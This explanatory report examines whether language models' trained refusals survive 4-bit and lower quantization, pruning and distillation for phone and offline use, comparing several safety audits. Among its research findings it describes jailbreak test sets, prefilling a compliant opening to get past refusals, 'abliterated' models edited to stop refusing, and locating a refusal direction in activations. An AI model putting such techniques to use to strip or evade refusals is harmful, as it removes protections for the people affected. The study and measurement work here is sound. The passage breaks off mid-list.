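# AI safety properties after model compression and offline deployment

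## What happens to a model between safety testing and a device?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, determine which token comes next. Developers train these models at 16 bits per weight and usually test them in that form, on servers they control. Phones, laptops, robots and isolated networks mostly run smaller copies, compressed to fit the device's memory. Compression changes the weights, and a chat model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests depends on them, so tests of the 16-bit version do not establish how the compressed copy behaves.

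According to *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026), developers usually evaluate a model at full precision and apply the result to the compressed copy, and hardly anyone tests the copy itself. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) points out that third parties, rather than the developer, often make the copy, using a single command. The original model is the 16-bit version, and a build is one compressed copy of it made with a given method and settings. A popular original can have dozens of builds.

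### Where refusal comes from

Meta released Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3.21 billion parameters, in September 2024. It is old by now, but Meta documented unusually well how it prepared the model for phones, and researchers still test it. According to the model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, which also covers the 3B version, Meta cut down a larger network and trained the result on up to 9 trillion tokens of text. This first stage, called pretraining, produces a text predictor. If the predictor is given a request for a poison recipe, it will continue the text in some plausible way, which could mean giving a recipe.

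Post-training turns the predictor into a chat model that declines. Meta ran several rounds of it, with three steps in each:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations, among them harmful requests followed by a refusal.
2. In rejection sampling, the model writes several replies to a prompt, and a scoring procedure keeps the best of them as new training examples.
3. In direct preference optimization, the training data are pairs of replies to one prompt, and each update makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other.

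Apple (2025) trained its own 3-billion-parameter phone model a little differently, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the second step, a separate reward model trained on human preferences scores the phone model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Meta included borderline prompts in the safety data as well as hostile ones, because a model trained only on refusals starts to decline harmless questions that sound alarming. This training leaves only a slightly different set of weights, which make the opening words of a refusal more probable than those of an answer after some prompts. The model file contains no list of forbidden topics and no rule that an engineer could read.

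### What surrounds a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so every request and reply passes through the provider's systems. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how a company can use this access to detect and respond to misuse. Classifiers, which are separate models that each look for one kind of violation, run during the conversation. If one flags a likely attempt to write malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt (the text that precedes the user's messages) or stop the reply. It can also warn the user or close the account. Anthropic also summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for misuse that looks innocent one message at a time, such as an automated influence campaign.

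Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. It also asks applicants to verify their identity for some cybersecurity work. OpenAI said in 2026 that it had trained its Astra model to refuse harmful cyber requests, added further protections against misuse, set up monitoring that can halt suspicious activity, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

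Anyone who downloads a weights file gets the model's trained refusals but none of the other protections. In the model card for gpt-oss, its downloadable models, OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot add mitigations or revoke access after release, and that developers may have to rebuild the missing protections themselves. Meta's card for Llama 3.2 states that the model is not meant to run in isolation. The card recommends pairing it on phones with Llama Guard 3-1B, a small guard model (a classifier that screens inputs or outputs), but the app's developer decides whether to install the guard model.

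### Quantization

A model with three billion 16-bit weights takes up 6 GB, which is too big for most phones. *Optimizing LLMs Using Quantization for Mobile Execution* (2025) notes that running the model takes even more memory. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which limits it to a few possible values, such as 16 values with four bits.

The software divides the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 64, and gives each group its own scale. Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.8 to 0.7. Sixteen levels have fifteen gaps, so the step is 1.5 / 15 = 0.1, and the levels run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, so its rounding error, the quantized weight minus the original, is −0.034. No weight in this group can move by more than half a step, 0.05.

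Apple prints the general formula:

w̃ = s · (clamp(round(w/s + z), q_min, q_max) − z)

Here s is the step, z is the whole-number code for a weight of zero, and the clamp keeps the result within the available codes. In the example, s = 0.1, z = 8 and the codes run from 0 to 15. The weight 0.234 becomes 0.234/0.1 + 8 = 10.34, which rounds to 10, and the file stores that code in four bits. When the model runs, the software computes (10 − 8) × 0.1 = 0.2.

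A single outlier increases the largest possible error for every weight in its group. If the largest weight were 2.2 instead of 0.7, the step would double to 0.2, and the largest possible error would also double. This is why groups are small and why the better methods handle outliers carefully.

The file also stores a scale and an offset for each group of weights. At 16 bits each, they add 32 bits per group, or half a bit per weight in a group of 64, so the "4-bit" build takes 4.5 bits per weight. Kaya gives the same figure for this format, and 5.0 for groups of 32. At 4.5 bits per weight, three billion weights take about 1.7 GB.

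Meta's own phone builds came out larger than that, because Meta used groups of 32 and kept the embedding and output layers at 8 bits. Meta measured them on a OnePlus 12, an Android phone:

| Llama 3.2 3B | File size (MB) | Memory in use (MB) | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 6,129 | 7,419 | 7.6 |
| SpinQuant build | 2,435 | 3,726 | 19.7 |
| QLoRA build | 2,529 | 4,060 | 18.5 |

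A running model takes up more memory than its file size, partly because it keeps a KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for reuse as the model generates text. Developers can quantize this cache separately from the weights, and Apple stores it at 8 bits.

The two Meta builds differ in how they were made as well as in size. SpinQuant takes a finished model, rotates its weight matrices to reduce the effect of outliers, and then rounds them. Meta tuned this procedure on a few hundred samples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For the QLoRA build, Meta trained the model further while simulating the rounding at every step so that the weights could adapt to it (quantization-aware training). It also repeated supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization on the same data as the original. Refusal examples therefore helped shape the QLoRA build's final weights,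 but not the tuning of SpinQuant's rounding. Ferrara criticizes the general practice of choosing such sample data to preserve capability.

Hobbyists and companies mostly encounter quantization through the names GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to keep each layer's output on sample text close to the original. Meta used it inside SpinQuant. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that act on the largest internal signals, then rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. GGUF is a file format for local models, used by programs such as llama.cpp. Its variants have names like Q4_K_M. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) explains that this variant keeps attention and embedding layers at higher precision and stores most other weights at 4 bits. Kaya's Q4_K_M builds average 5.00 bits per weight, so they are less compressed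 than the "Q4" label suggests. In the cases Ferrara examined, labels instead understated the real compression, by a factor of three to 14.

Four-bit compression is a compromise between quality and memory use. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) cites earlier work in which quality dropped markedly below 4 bits, while versions above 6 bits exceeded a phone's memory. In *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026), 4-bit versions ran 46–54% faster than 8-bit ones on an ordinary processor, and their perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), rose by less than half a point. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that by 2026 flagship phones could run 4-bit models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters.

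Apple went lower, to 2 bits per weight, which allows four levels, and used quantization-aware training to limit the loss of quality. Its phone model's score fell from 67.8 to 64.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 85.1 to 82.3 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Apple also tested for safety, but these before-and-after scores don't measure refusals.

### Pruning and distillation

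Pruning removes parts of a model. Unstructured pruning sets scattered individual weights to zero, which may not save any memory or time on a phone or laptop. *Compression Technique Interactions* found that it changed neither speed nor memory use in llama.cpp, because the program stores a zero like any other number. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or layers. This does shrink the matrices, but the model usually needs more training to recover.

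A newer variant prunes the model separately for each request. In June 2026 Apple introduced a 20-billion-parameter phone model. The phone keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion parameters into working memory, chosen to suit the prompt, so in effect it runs different small models for different requests.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's output. The student can imitate the teacher's finished replies or match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than the single next token in ordinary text. Meta used the second method for Llama 3.2, with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as teachers. Apple retrained its 2025 phone model on the last tenth of its training text, about 1.4 trillion tokens, with a larger model as teacher.

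The order of these operations affects refusal behaviour. Meta pruned and distilled first, then did safety training on the network it would release, so only quantization could alter the result. A third party that prunes a finished chat model, or distils one into a student, is compressing after safety training, and it would have to repeat that training to restore any refusal behaviour that was lost.

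### Three states of connection

Once the model build is on a device, how much its developer can see depends on the device's connection. Under strictly offline deployment, the developer receives no usage data and cannot change the model at will. Actual devices depart from this definition in different ways.

Some devices connect only intermittently. A field robot or a surveyor's tablet may go days without a network before it uploads its logs and fetches an update, so oversight is possible but delayed. Reddi's *Generative AI at the Edge* gives the two usual reasons for running the model locally in such cases: the device has to keep working when the network drops, and for robots and augmented-reality glasses the round trip to a data centre takes too long.

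Phones are different because they are online nearly all day, and it is a promise of privacy that keeps the developer from monitoring the model. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* describes a mental-health app that runs its models on the phone to protect privacy. Apple says it does not train its models on users' private data or interactions, and it relies partly on feedback that people choose to submit to improve its features. It can still ship a new version of the model. Meta can neither collect such feedback through a downloaded copy of Llama nor replace that copy, even if the phone is online. Cost is another reason to run a model on the user's phone, because the app then has no server bill for it, and Apple offers its phone model to app developers free of charge.

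A fully isolated model runs on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the public internet. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and some industrial operators use such networks to protect secrets and block attackers. They bring in new models on physical media or through a controlled transfer, and a model's developer may never learn that it is running there. However, the network's owner can log every prompt, so an air-gapped model may be monitored more closely than one on a private phone.

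### How researchers count refusals

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or adversarial requests that it complies with. The two may not add up to 100%, because some replies are gibberish and may be counted as neither. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. It should be measured alongside the refusal rate, since a model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate. Developers increasingly report both. For example, OpenAI wrote in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

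Test sets run to hundreds or thousands of replies, so researchers usually have a judge model read each request and reply and label whether the reply complies, but these labels are sometimes wrong. In one of Kaya's tests, the judge found harmful content in 21.1% of a model's replies, while a human labeller found it in 38.3%. The gap arose largely because many replies hit the length limit just as they were beginning to comply.

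Kaya also reports how Llama 3.2 3B responded to 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's refusals). The original complied with 45.0% of them and a 4-bit build with 34.8%, a difference of 41 prompts. That drop can be reported as 10.25 percentage points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0) or as 23% relative to the original's rate. The build declined 54 prompts that the original had answered, and answered 13 that the original had declined. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its lower compliance rate does not mean that it had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

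## Do quantized models still refuse harmful requests?

Quantized models usually still refuse harmful requests. At 8 bits per weight, researchers have found almost no change in refusals, and many 4-bit builds behave much like their originals. But some 4-bit builds appear to have lost a large share of their refusals, and losses become more common below 4 bits. Nobody has yet established why some 4-bit builds keep their refusals and others don't. The published audits conflict, in one case over the same model compressed with the same method.

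### Early studies

Researchers have studied this question since at least 2024, when Hong and colleagues published *Decoding Compressed Trust*, on the trustworthiness of compressed language models. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) cites it among several studies in which models' safety-related behaviour changed while the models stayed about as useful as before.

Studies disagree about whether quantization makes models more or less safe. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) found that 8-bit models stayed as safe as their originals, while 4-bit models tended to be less safe, by 10.5% for Llama 3. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported a loss of safety with every quantization method tested. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six earlier studies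 and found that they did not agree. In one, quantized models resisted complex jailbreaks better than their originals did, and another found no clear link between quantization and resistance to attack.

Part of the problem was that three of those six studies used only multiple-choice questions, which measure whether a model can recognise a safe answer rather than whether it refuses a dangerous request. Kharinaev and colleagues demonstrated this gap by comparing Llama-3.1-8B with an "abliterated" copy, edited so that it seldom refuses. Both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. When the two models had to write replies to 1,067 harmful or provocative questions, a judge model rated 93.1% of the original's replies safe, but only 63.3% of the edited copy's.

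### Large losses in some 4-bit builds

Kadadekar's June 2026 audit covers 51 combinations of model and format. The six models come from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families and have 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters. Each was tested in six or seven GGUF versions, down to the 2-bit Q2_K, and the audit also includes five AWQ and six GPTQ versions at 4 bits. Every version received 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The refusal score is based on plain harmful requests from AdvBench, a public dataset, and on jailbreak prompts. The published changes in that score are all multiples of 1/220, so it apparently uses 220 prompts per version.

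Kadadekar wanted to know whether a company could skip safety tests if a build passed its quality checks. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer. Kadadekar flagged a build if its BERTScore fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine builds met both conditions, and a tenth just missed the quality limit. The last column below comes from Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a longer data report on Kadadekar's research site.

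| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals, by keyword (points) | Change in refusals, by judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | not listed |
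| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | not listed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

For these ten builds, Kadadekar's paper lists the losses in refusal rate as measured by keyword matching. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a familiar phrase such as "I can't assist with". By this count, Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell from about 94% of the prompts to about 25% when it was quantized with GPTQ.

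Keyword counts can be badly wrong. Mistral-7B phrases its refusals unusually, and at 8 bits keyword matching detected refusals in 23.6% of its replies, while the judge model detected them in 91.3%. The refusal rate of the 2-bit build of Llama-3.2-1B fell 56.8 points by keyword count but only 2.3 by the judge's count, which suggests that it still refused, but in different words. By the judge's figures, the drops for all three GGUF builds in the table fall below the ten-point threshold. The drops for the AWQ and GPTQ builds with a listed figure are still well above it.

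Kadadekar also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first judge, Google's Gemma 3 12B, on 89.9% of them. Chimeraforge reports that the refusal rate across the AWQ and GPTQ builds fell by 34.4 points under Claude and 34.5 under Gemma, so the choice of judge probably did not cause the drop. Kadadekar also reports that none of the ten builds changed category under Claude. That is hard to reconcile with Gemma's figures for the three GGUF builds, and their place on the list is doubtful.

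The GGUF builds that people commonly run on laptops did much better. By the judge's count, refusals fell by at most 1.4 points among the six Q4_K_M builds and 0.7 points among the six Q5_K_M builds. The largest change in both formats was an increase of 2.7 points. Keyword matching showed a 10-point loss in Llama-3.2-3B's Q4_K_M build, but by the judge's count both this build and its original refused every request.

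Four of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds were not on the list, two of them only because their quality collapsed too. Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate, measured by keyword, fell 24.5 points under AWQ and 47.7 under GPTQ, and its BERTScore fell about 13 points in each case. An ordinary quality check would have caught both builds. Quality and refusals tended to fall together across this model's builds, but in Phi-2 they tended to move in opposite directions. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures and found that every pair was positively related in some models and negatively related in others. A good quality score was therefore not a reliable sign that a model still refused harmful requests.

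### Small and inconsistent changes elsewhere

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, published the same month as Kadadekar's paper, Prasad and Pal (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, as 8-bit GPTQ builds and as 4-bit AWQ builds, using six temperature settings. Six judge models labelled about 2,000 replies from each of the 161 resulting configurations.

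Seven of the nine models had the same or a lower attack success rate at 4 bits. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety behaviour before compression. Its rate nearly doubled, from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. Their result is hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's, particularly for AWQ, where Kadadekar rejected four of five builds for deployment.

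The audit by Kharinaev and colleagues falls between the two. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with four methods: AWQ, QUIK, QUIP# and AQLM. QUIK leaves the most influential weights unrounded. QUIP# and AQLM use vector quantization, which replaces several weights at once with an entry from a shared table and makes 2-bit builds more practical. For prompts, the researchers took an existing safety set, asked GPT-4o how likely a model would be to decline each question, and discarded those with a low score. They reviewed the rest by hand, which left the 1,067 questions mentioned above. The table gives the share of replies that their judge model rated safe.

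| Build | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

No method was best for both models. QUIK left Llama's score unchanged but was the worst 4-bit method for Mistral, where AWQ did best. The number of bits did not determine the ranking either, since Llama's 2-bit AQLM build scored higher than its 4-bit QUIP# build. Kaya, who cites the audit with 66 builds instead of the original 24 settings, reports that no method was consistently the safest.

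A model can answer a provocative question harmlessly, so a safe reply is not always a refusal. Still, the AWQ losses here, 3.6 points for Llama and 1.7 for Mistral, are far smaller than most of those Kadadekar measured. The size of the loss also depended on the prompts, since the same AWQ build of Llama lost only 0.6 points on the older, unfiltered set.

Kharinaev and colleagues, unusually, paid people to check the replies. Five linguists labelled all 1,067 replies from each of four versions of Llama. They rated 90.6% of the original's replies safe and 90.8% of the 4-bit QUIK build's, which confirms that this build had changed very little. They rated 78.8% of the 2-bit QUIP# build's replies safe. About half of that 12-point drop came from unsafe replies, which rose from 7.4% to 13.5%. Most of the rest came from gibberish or repeated text, which rose from 0.7% to 6.3% and made the model less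 useful. The 12-point drop therefore overstates how much more dangerous the model became.

### Sampling temperature

Most of these tests run the model at temperature 0, where it always writes the most probable next token. Apps often use a higher temperature, which makes the choice of token more random. A quantized model that refuses a request in a temperature-0 test might therefore comply in an app when a user sends the same request a second or third time.

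Prasad and Pal found that sampling temperature mattered more than quantization. Raising it changed the average attack success rate only modestly, but made vulnerable models' decisions on a given request much less stable. Their measure of this instability reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, saw a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, whose refusal decisions flipped 5.1% of the time at temperature 0 and 23.6% at 1.0. Even so, Larsen's models complied with harmful requests least often at 1.0, possibly because their replies had become too incoherent to help.

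Lower temperatures are not always safer for a particular request. In one example from Chen and colleagues, Llama-2-7B refused at its default temperature of 0.9 and complied at 0.7.

Quantization and a high sampling temperature could in principle amplify each other's effects, with rounding weakening a refusal and randomness then causing it to fail. Prasad and Pal tested for this with an index that is positive when the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so they found no systematic compounding. A 4-bit model run at a high temperature usually has few problems beyond those caused by the temperature.

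### One model, one method, two results

Studies disagree most sharply about Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that AWQ cut its refusals by 22.7 points, but in November 2026 Kaya compressed the same model with AWQ and found no significant change.

| Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ | Kadadekar | Kaya |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Refusals down 22.7 points | Compliance up 1.0 point (95% interval −3.0 to +4.8) |
| Prompts | Plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, apparently 220 | 400 jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak set |
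| Original's behaviour | Refused every request, by the judge's count | Complied with 45.0% |
| Software that made the build | AutoAWQ | mlx-lm |
| Weights per group | 128 | 64 |
| Bits per weight | About 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Software that ran the original | Ollama | MLX |
| Software that ran the AWQ build | Transformers | MLX |
| Judge | Gemma 3 12B, and keywords | Qwen2.5-14B |

The two studies contradict each other even more plainly on GPTQ. In Kadadekar's audit, GPTQ lowered this model's refusal rate by 20.9 points, whereas the jailbreak compliance rate of Kaya's GPTQ build was 5.2 points lower than the original's. The studies agree on Q4_K_M, for which Kadadekar's judge found no change and Kaya found a 2.5-point difference that was not statistically significant.

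The judges are the least likely cause of the difference between Kadadekar's and Kaya's results. Keyword matching and Gemma gave identical losses for Kadadekar's AWQ build, and Claude's judgments largely matched Gemma's across the audit. Kaya's judge uses a slightly different criterion, whether the reply delivers what the user requested, and it undercounts harmful replies. But to hide a 20-point loss, it would have to miss far more harmful replies from the AWQ build than from the original model.

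The software that ran the models is a more plausible explanation. Chimeraforge reports that the GGUF versions, including the 16-bit originals, ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, a Python library. Each AWQ figure therefore reflects differences in both the model and the program. Kaya ran the original and the AWQ build in the same program. Kadadekar also used one program for the original and the Q4_K_M build, and the two audits agree on that format.

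Changing the program that runs a model can change how often it refuses, even without compression. In Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 136*, unquantized models refused less often in vLLM and TGI than their GGUF versions did in Ollama. The proposed cause is the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. A GGUF file includes a template, while vLLM and TGI read theirs from a separate configuration file, and the two templates may differ. The gap in refusal rate was about 6 points for Llama-3.2-3B. For the most affected model, the refusal rate on jailbreaks was 92.5% in Ollama and 50.0% in the other programs.

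If Transformers behaves like vLLM and TGI, the change of program would explain roughly a quarter of the 22.7-point loss and leave about 17 points unexplained. It might explain more of the losses in other models. It also seems likely from the quality scores that something besides quantization differed between the runs. When Kadadekar's Llama-3.2-1B was converted to a GPTQ build, its score on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the wording of a reference answer, rose by 27 points, and the 3B version's score rose by 18. Chimeraforge suggests that the builds wrote longer, more structured answers that happened to score well, but rounding a model's weights should not improve its answers this much.

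Running the original Llama-3.2-3B in Transformers, with the same prompts and template as the AWQ build, would test this directly, but neither audit reports such a run. FriendliAI's *Quantization Details* describes an August 2026 check that ran the original model in Transformers, but it tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on only 40 prompts, too few to settle the question for Llama-3.2-3B.

Differences in prompts could also explain part of the gap. A model that initially refuses every request can only lose refusals, while one that already complies with 45% of requests can gain or lose them. Rounding might weaken refusals of plain requests without changing responses to elaborate jailbreaks. Kaya tested the AWQ build of this model only on jailbreaks, so the results cannot rule this out. Kadadekar's score includes some jailbreaks, which makes prompts less convincing as the whole explanation.

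Finally, the two AWQ builds are different files. Kadadekar's has larger groups and fewer bits per weight, so its rounding is coarser, and the two programs may have used different sample text to choose the rounded values. Neither researcher tested the other's build. Separating the explanations would require running both builds and the original in both programs, on both sets of prompts. Until then, the 22.7-point loss is best read as a result for one build in one set-up, not as a property of AWQ.

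### Bit width, format and model size

The audits agree most closely at 8 bits. Kadadekar's four Q8_0 builds changed by at most 2.6 points by the judge's count. One of Kaya's 8-bit builds complied with jailbreaks 2.8 points less often than its original, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The evidence at 5 and 6 bits is also reassuring, but it comes almost entirely from Kadadekar, whose twelve Q5_K_M and Q6_K builds changed by at most 2.7 points.

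At 4 bits, how well a model keeps its refusals depends on the format, and Q4_K_M has the best record. Kadadekar tested it on six models and Kaya on two, and neither found a substantial net change in refusals as counted by a judge. The format's extra bits per weight may help. Results for AWQ and GPTQ range from no change to the losses in Kadadekar's table. Most of the builds with large losses come from that audit, and its comparison for these two formats is also the least well controlled.

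Below 4 bits, both safety and general quality tend to suffer. Judge scores for Kadadekar's Q2_K builds changed by up to 16.4 points. Both of Kharinaev's models lost more under QUIP# at 2 bits than at 4, though Llama lost only slightly more. However, a low bit count does not prove a build unsafe. Llama's 2-bit AQLM build lost 4 points, about as much as its 4-bit AWQ build.

The evidence on model size is weaker. The largest losses occurred in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the range that fits most easily on a phone, but small models are often less safe to begin with. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* found that the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2 was 23.2% less safe on average than the 1.5-billion version, and that this difference in size mattered more than quantization. The results for SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-7B fit the idea that weak safety training, more than size, makes a model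 fragile. Mistral-7B started with a lower safety score than Llama-3.1-8B and lost more at 2 bits. Llama-3.2-1B is a counterexample, unless the change of program caused most of its loss. It refused nearly everything before compression and then had the largest loss of all. Kadadekar's and Kharinaev's audits stop at 8 billion parameters, so they cannot show whether larger models lose less safety.

All of these figures are for quantized weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that quantizing the KV cache can also remove refusals. The four recent audits tested only models quantized after training, not models built with quantization-aware training, so they provide no evidence about Apple's 2-bit phone model or Meta's QLoRA build of Llama 3.2.

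## Why does rounding change refusal in some models and not others?

Rounding can turn a refusal into an answer when the model was already close to answering, or when a build's particular rounding errors push its decisions toward answering. A simple noise model explains much about the first case, but the second is harder to explain. In a November 2026 experiment, Kaya traced changes in two models to the specific pattern of their rounding errors, but found no measurement that would have predicted them. Researchers better understand the effects of rounding the KV cache, where a few channels with very large values cause much of the damage and engineers can often repair it.

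### Where a model commits to refusing

Whether a chat model refuses or answers depends largely on the first few tokens of its reply. A reply that starts with "I can't" will most likely continue as a refusal, and one that starts with "Sure, here is" as an answer. Kaya credits this finding to Qi and colleagues (2025), who also showed that people can exploit it by prefilling, which means writing the start of a compliant reply and letting the model continue. Open models often continue the answer even when they would have refused the request on its own.

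For every token a model processes, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal depends mainly on one direction in the space of these numbers, the refusal direction. To find it, researchers average the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Xu and colleagues used 50 pairs of prompts and read the activations at the last token. A model usually refuses a prompt whose activations lie far along this direction. Later work found several such directions, though very few compared with the thousands of numbers in each layer.

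Refusal therefore depends on a small part of the model's activity at the start of the reply. Perplexity averages over everything the model predicts, so it can miss a disturbance there.

### Margins

Suppose that a model computes a score for each request and refuses if the score exceeds a threshold. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold. Xu and colleagues write it as

m = w·h − θ

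where h stands for the activations, w for the direction that matters to refusal and θ for the threshold. A positive margin means a refusal and a negative one an answer. Rounding changes the margin a little. If the changes behave like Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a typical size σ, the probability that a decision flips is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A request exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of flipping. The chance is 31% at a margin of 0.5σ, about 7% at 1.5σ and 0.1% at 3σ.

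If the original model refuses 1,000 requests, 900 with a margin of 3σ and 100 with a margin of 0.5σ, the formula predicts about 32 flips at 4 bits, 31 of them among the 100 weak refusals. Going from 4 bits to 3 leaves seven gaps between the levels instead of 15, which roughly doubles the rounding error. With σ doubled, the formula predicts about 100 flips, including 60 among the 900 stronger refusals, up from about one at 4 bits. A model can therefore lose refusals quite suddenly as the number of bits falls.

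Rounding noise can flip decisions in both directions. Requests that the original model almost refused can become refusals, so many individual decisions can change while the refusal rate stays the same. Because the noise has a mean of zero, no decision is more than 50% likely to flip, however large the noise is. If a build loses 90% of its refusals, something other than this kind of noise must be involved.

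### Where the noise model fits

Reward models, which score a chat model's replies during training, are convenient for testing the formula because each comparison of two replies produces a numerical margin. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) used four methods to compress reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to 4 bits, then had them pick the better reply in 2,985 pairs. They estimated σ from half of the pairs and used it to predict the flips in the other half.

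Quantization flipped between 1.1% and 12.3% of the choices. In every setting, at least 89% of the flips were at margins below 2σ. The formula overpredicted the number of flips in all 30 settings, usually by 20–45%, so its estimates are conservative for these models. The flips often cancelled out. In one model with a billion parameters, 119 choices flipped, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, and accuracy changed by 0.03 points.

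The same measurements suggest why small models might be fragile. With one of the four methods, the share of decisions with margins below 2σ fell from 24.9% in a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 7.0% in an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the share of flipped choices fell from 6.8% to 1.2%. If refusals behave the same way, rounding could change more of them in a phone-sized model than in a larger one. The audits of refusal only weakly support this, and Shewale and colleagues tested preferences between replies, not refusals.

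Research on other kinds of decisions suggests the same explanation. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) studied models that fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Among nearly tied choices, 47% flipped in one model and 51% in another, close to the predicted 50%. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) studied models that call software tools and found that quantization mostly increased the frequency of mistakes the original already made occasionally. Only 0.18% of the failures were new. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found that up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score did not change, and that the model's uncertainty strongly influenced which answers switched.

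### Where it underpredicts

The formula does worse on chat models acting as judges, which compare two replies and name the better one. Shewale and colleagues found more flips than the formula predicted in two of six settings. In the worst case, it predicted a flip rate of 23.6% and they observed 37.6%. Many of these flips occurred at margins of 3σ to 5σ, where Gaussian noise should cause almost none.

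Razan and Shivam (2026), whose results Kaya summarizes, found a similar gap for refusals when they compared real 4-bit rounding with random noise in the weights. They measured the margin at the first token of the reply. The refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model, as the margin account predicts, but real rounding broke more of them than the noise model predicted. Kaya also cites a study of 16 models by Wu and colleagues (2026), who concluded that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise.

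One way to amend the formula is to let the noise have a nonzero average, so that a build also shifts every margin by the same amount. A refusal with a margin of 1.5σ has a 7% chance of flipping under noise that averages zero. A shift of 0.5σ towards answering raises that chance to 16%, and an equal shift towards refusing lowers it to 2%. Even a shift this small could noticeably change the refusal rate.

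Rounding could change how often a model refuses for two reasons. The model may tend to refuse less, or more, whenever anything disturbs its weights, in which case every build with errors of the same size should shift the same way. Or the change may depend on the exact errors that a quantization method makes in that model, in which case each build needs its own test.

### Kaya's two opposite shifts

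Kaya set out to separate these explanations, using Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit build of each model used plain rounding to the nearest level, with groups of 64 weights. Kaya ran the builds in two settings:

- In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests, with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written. These tokens came from a copy of the same model edited to remove its refusals, and every build of the model continued from the same ones.
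- In the free start, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and opened the reply itself.

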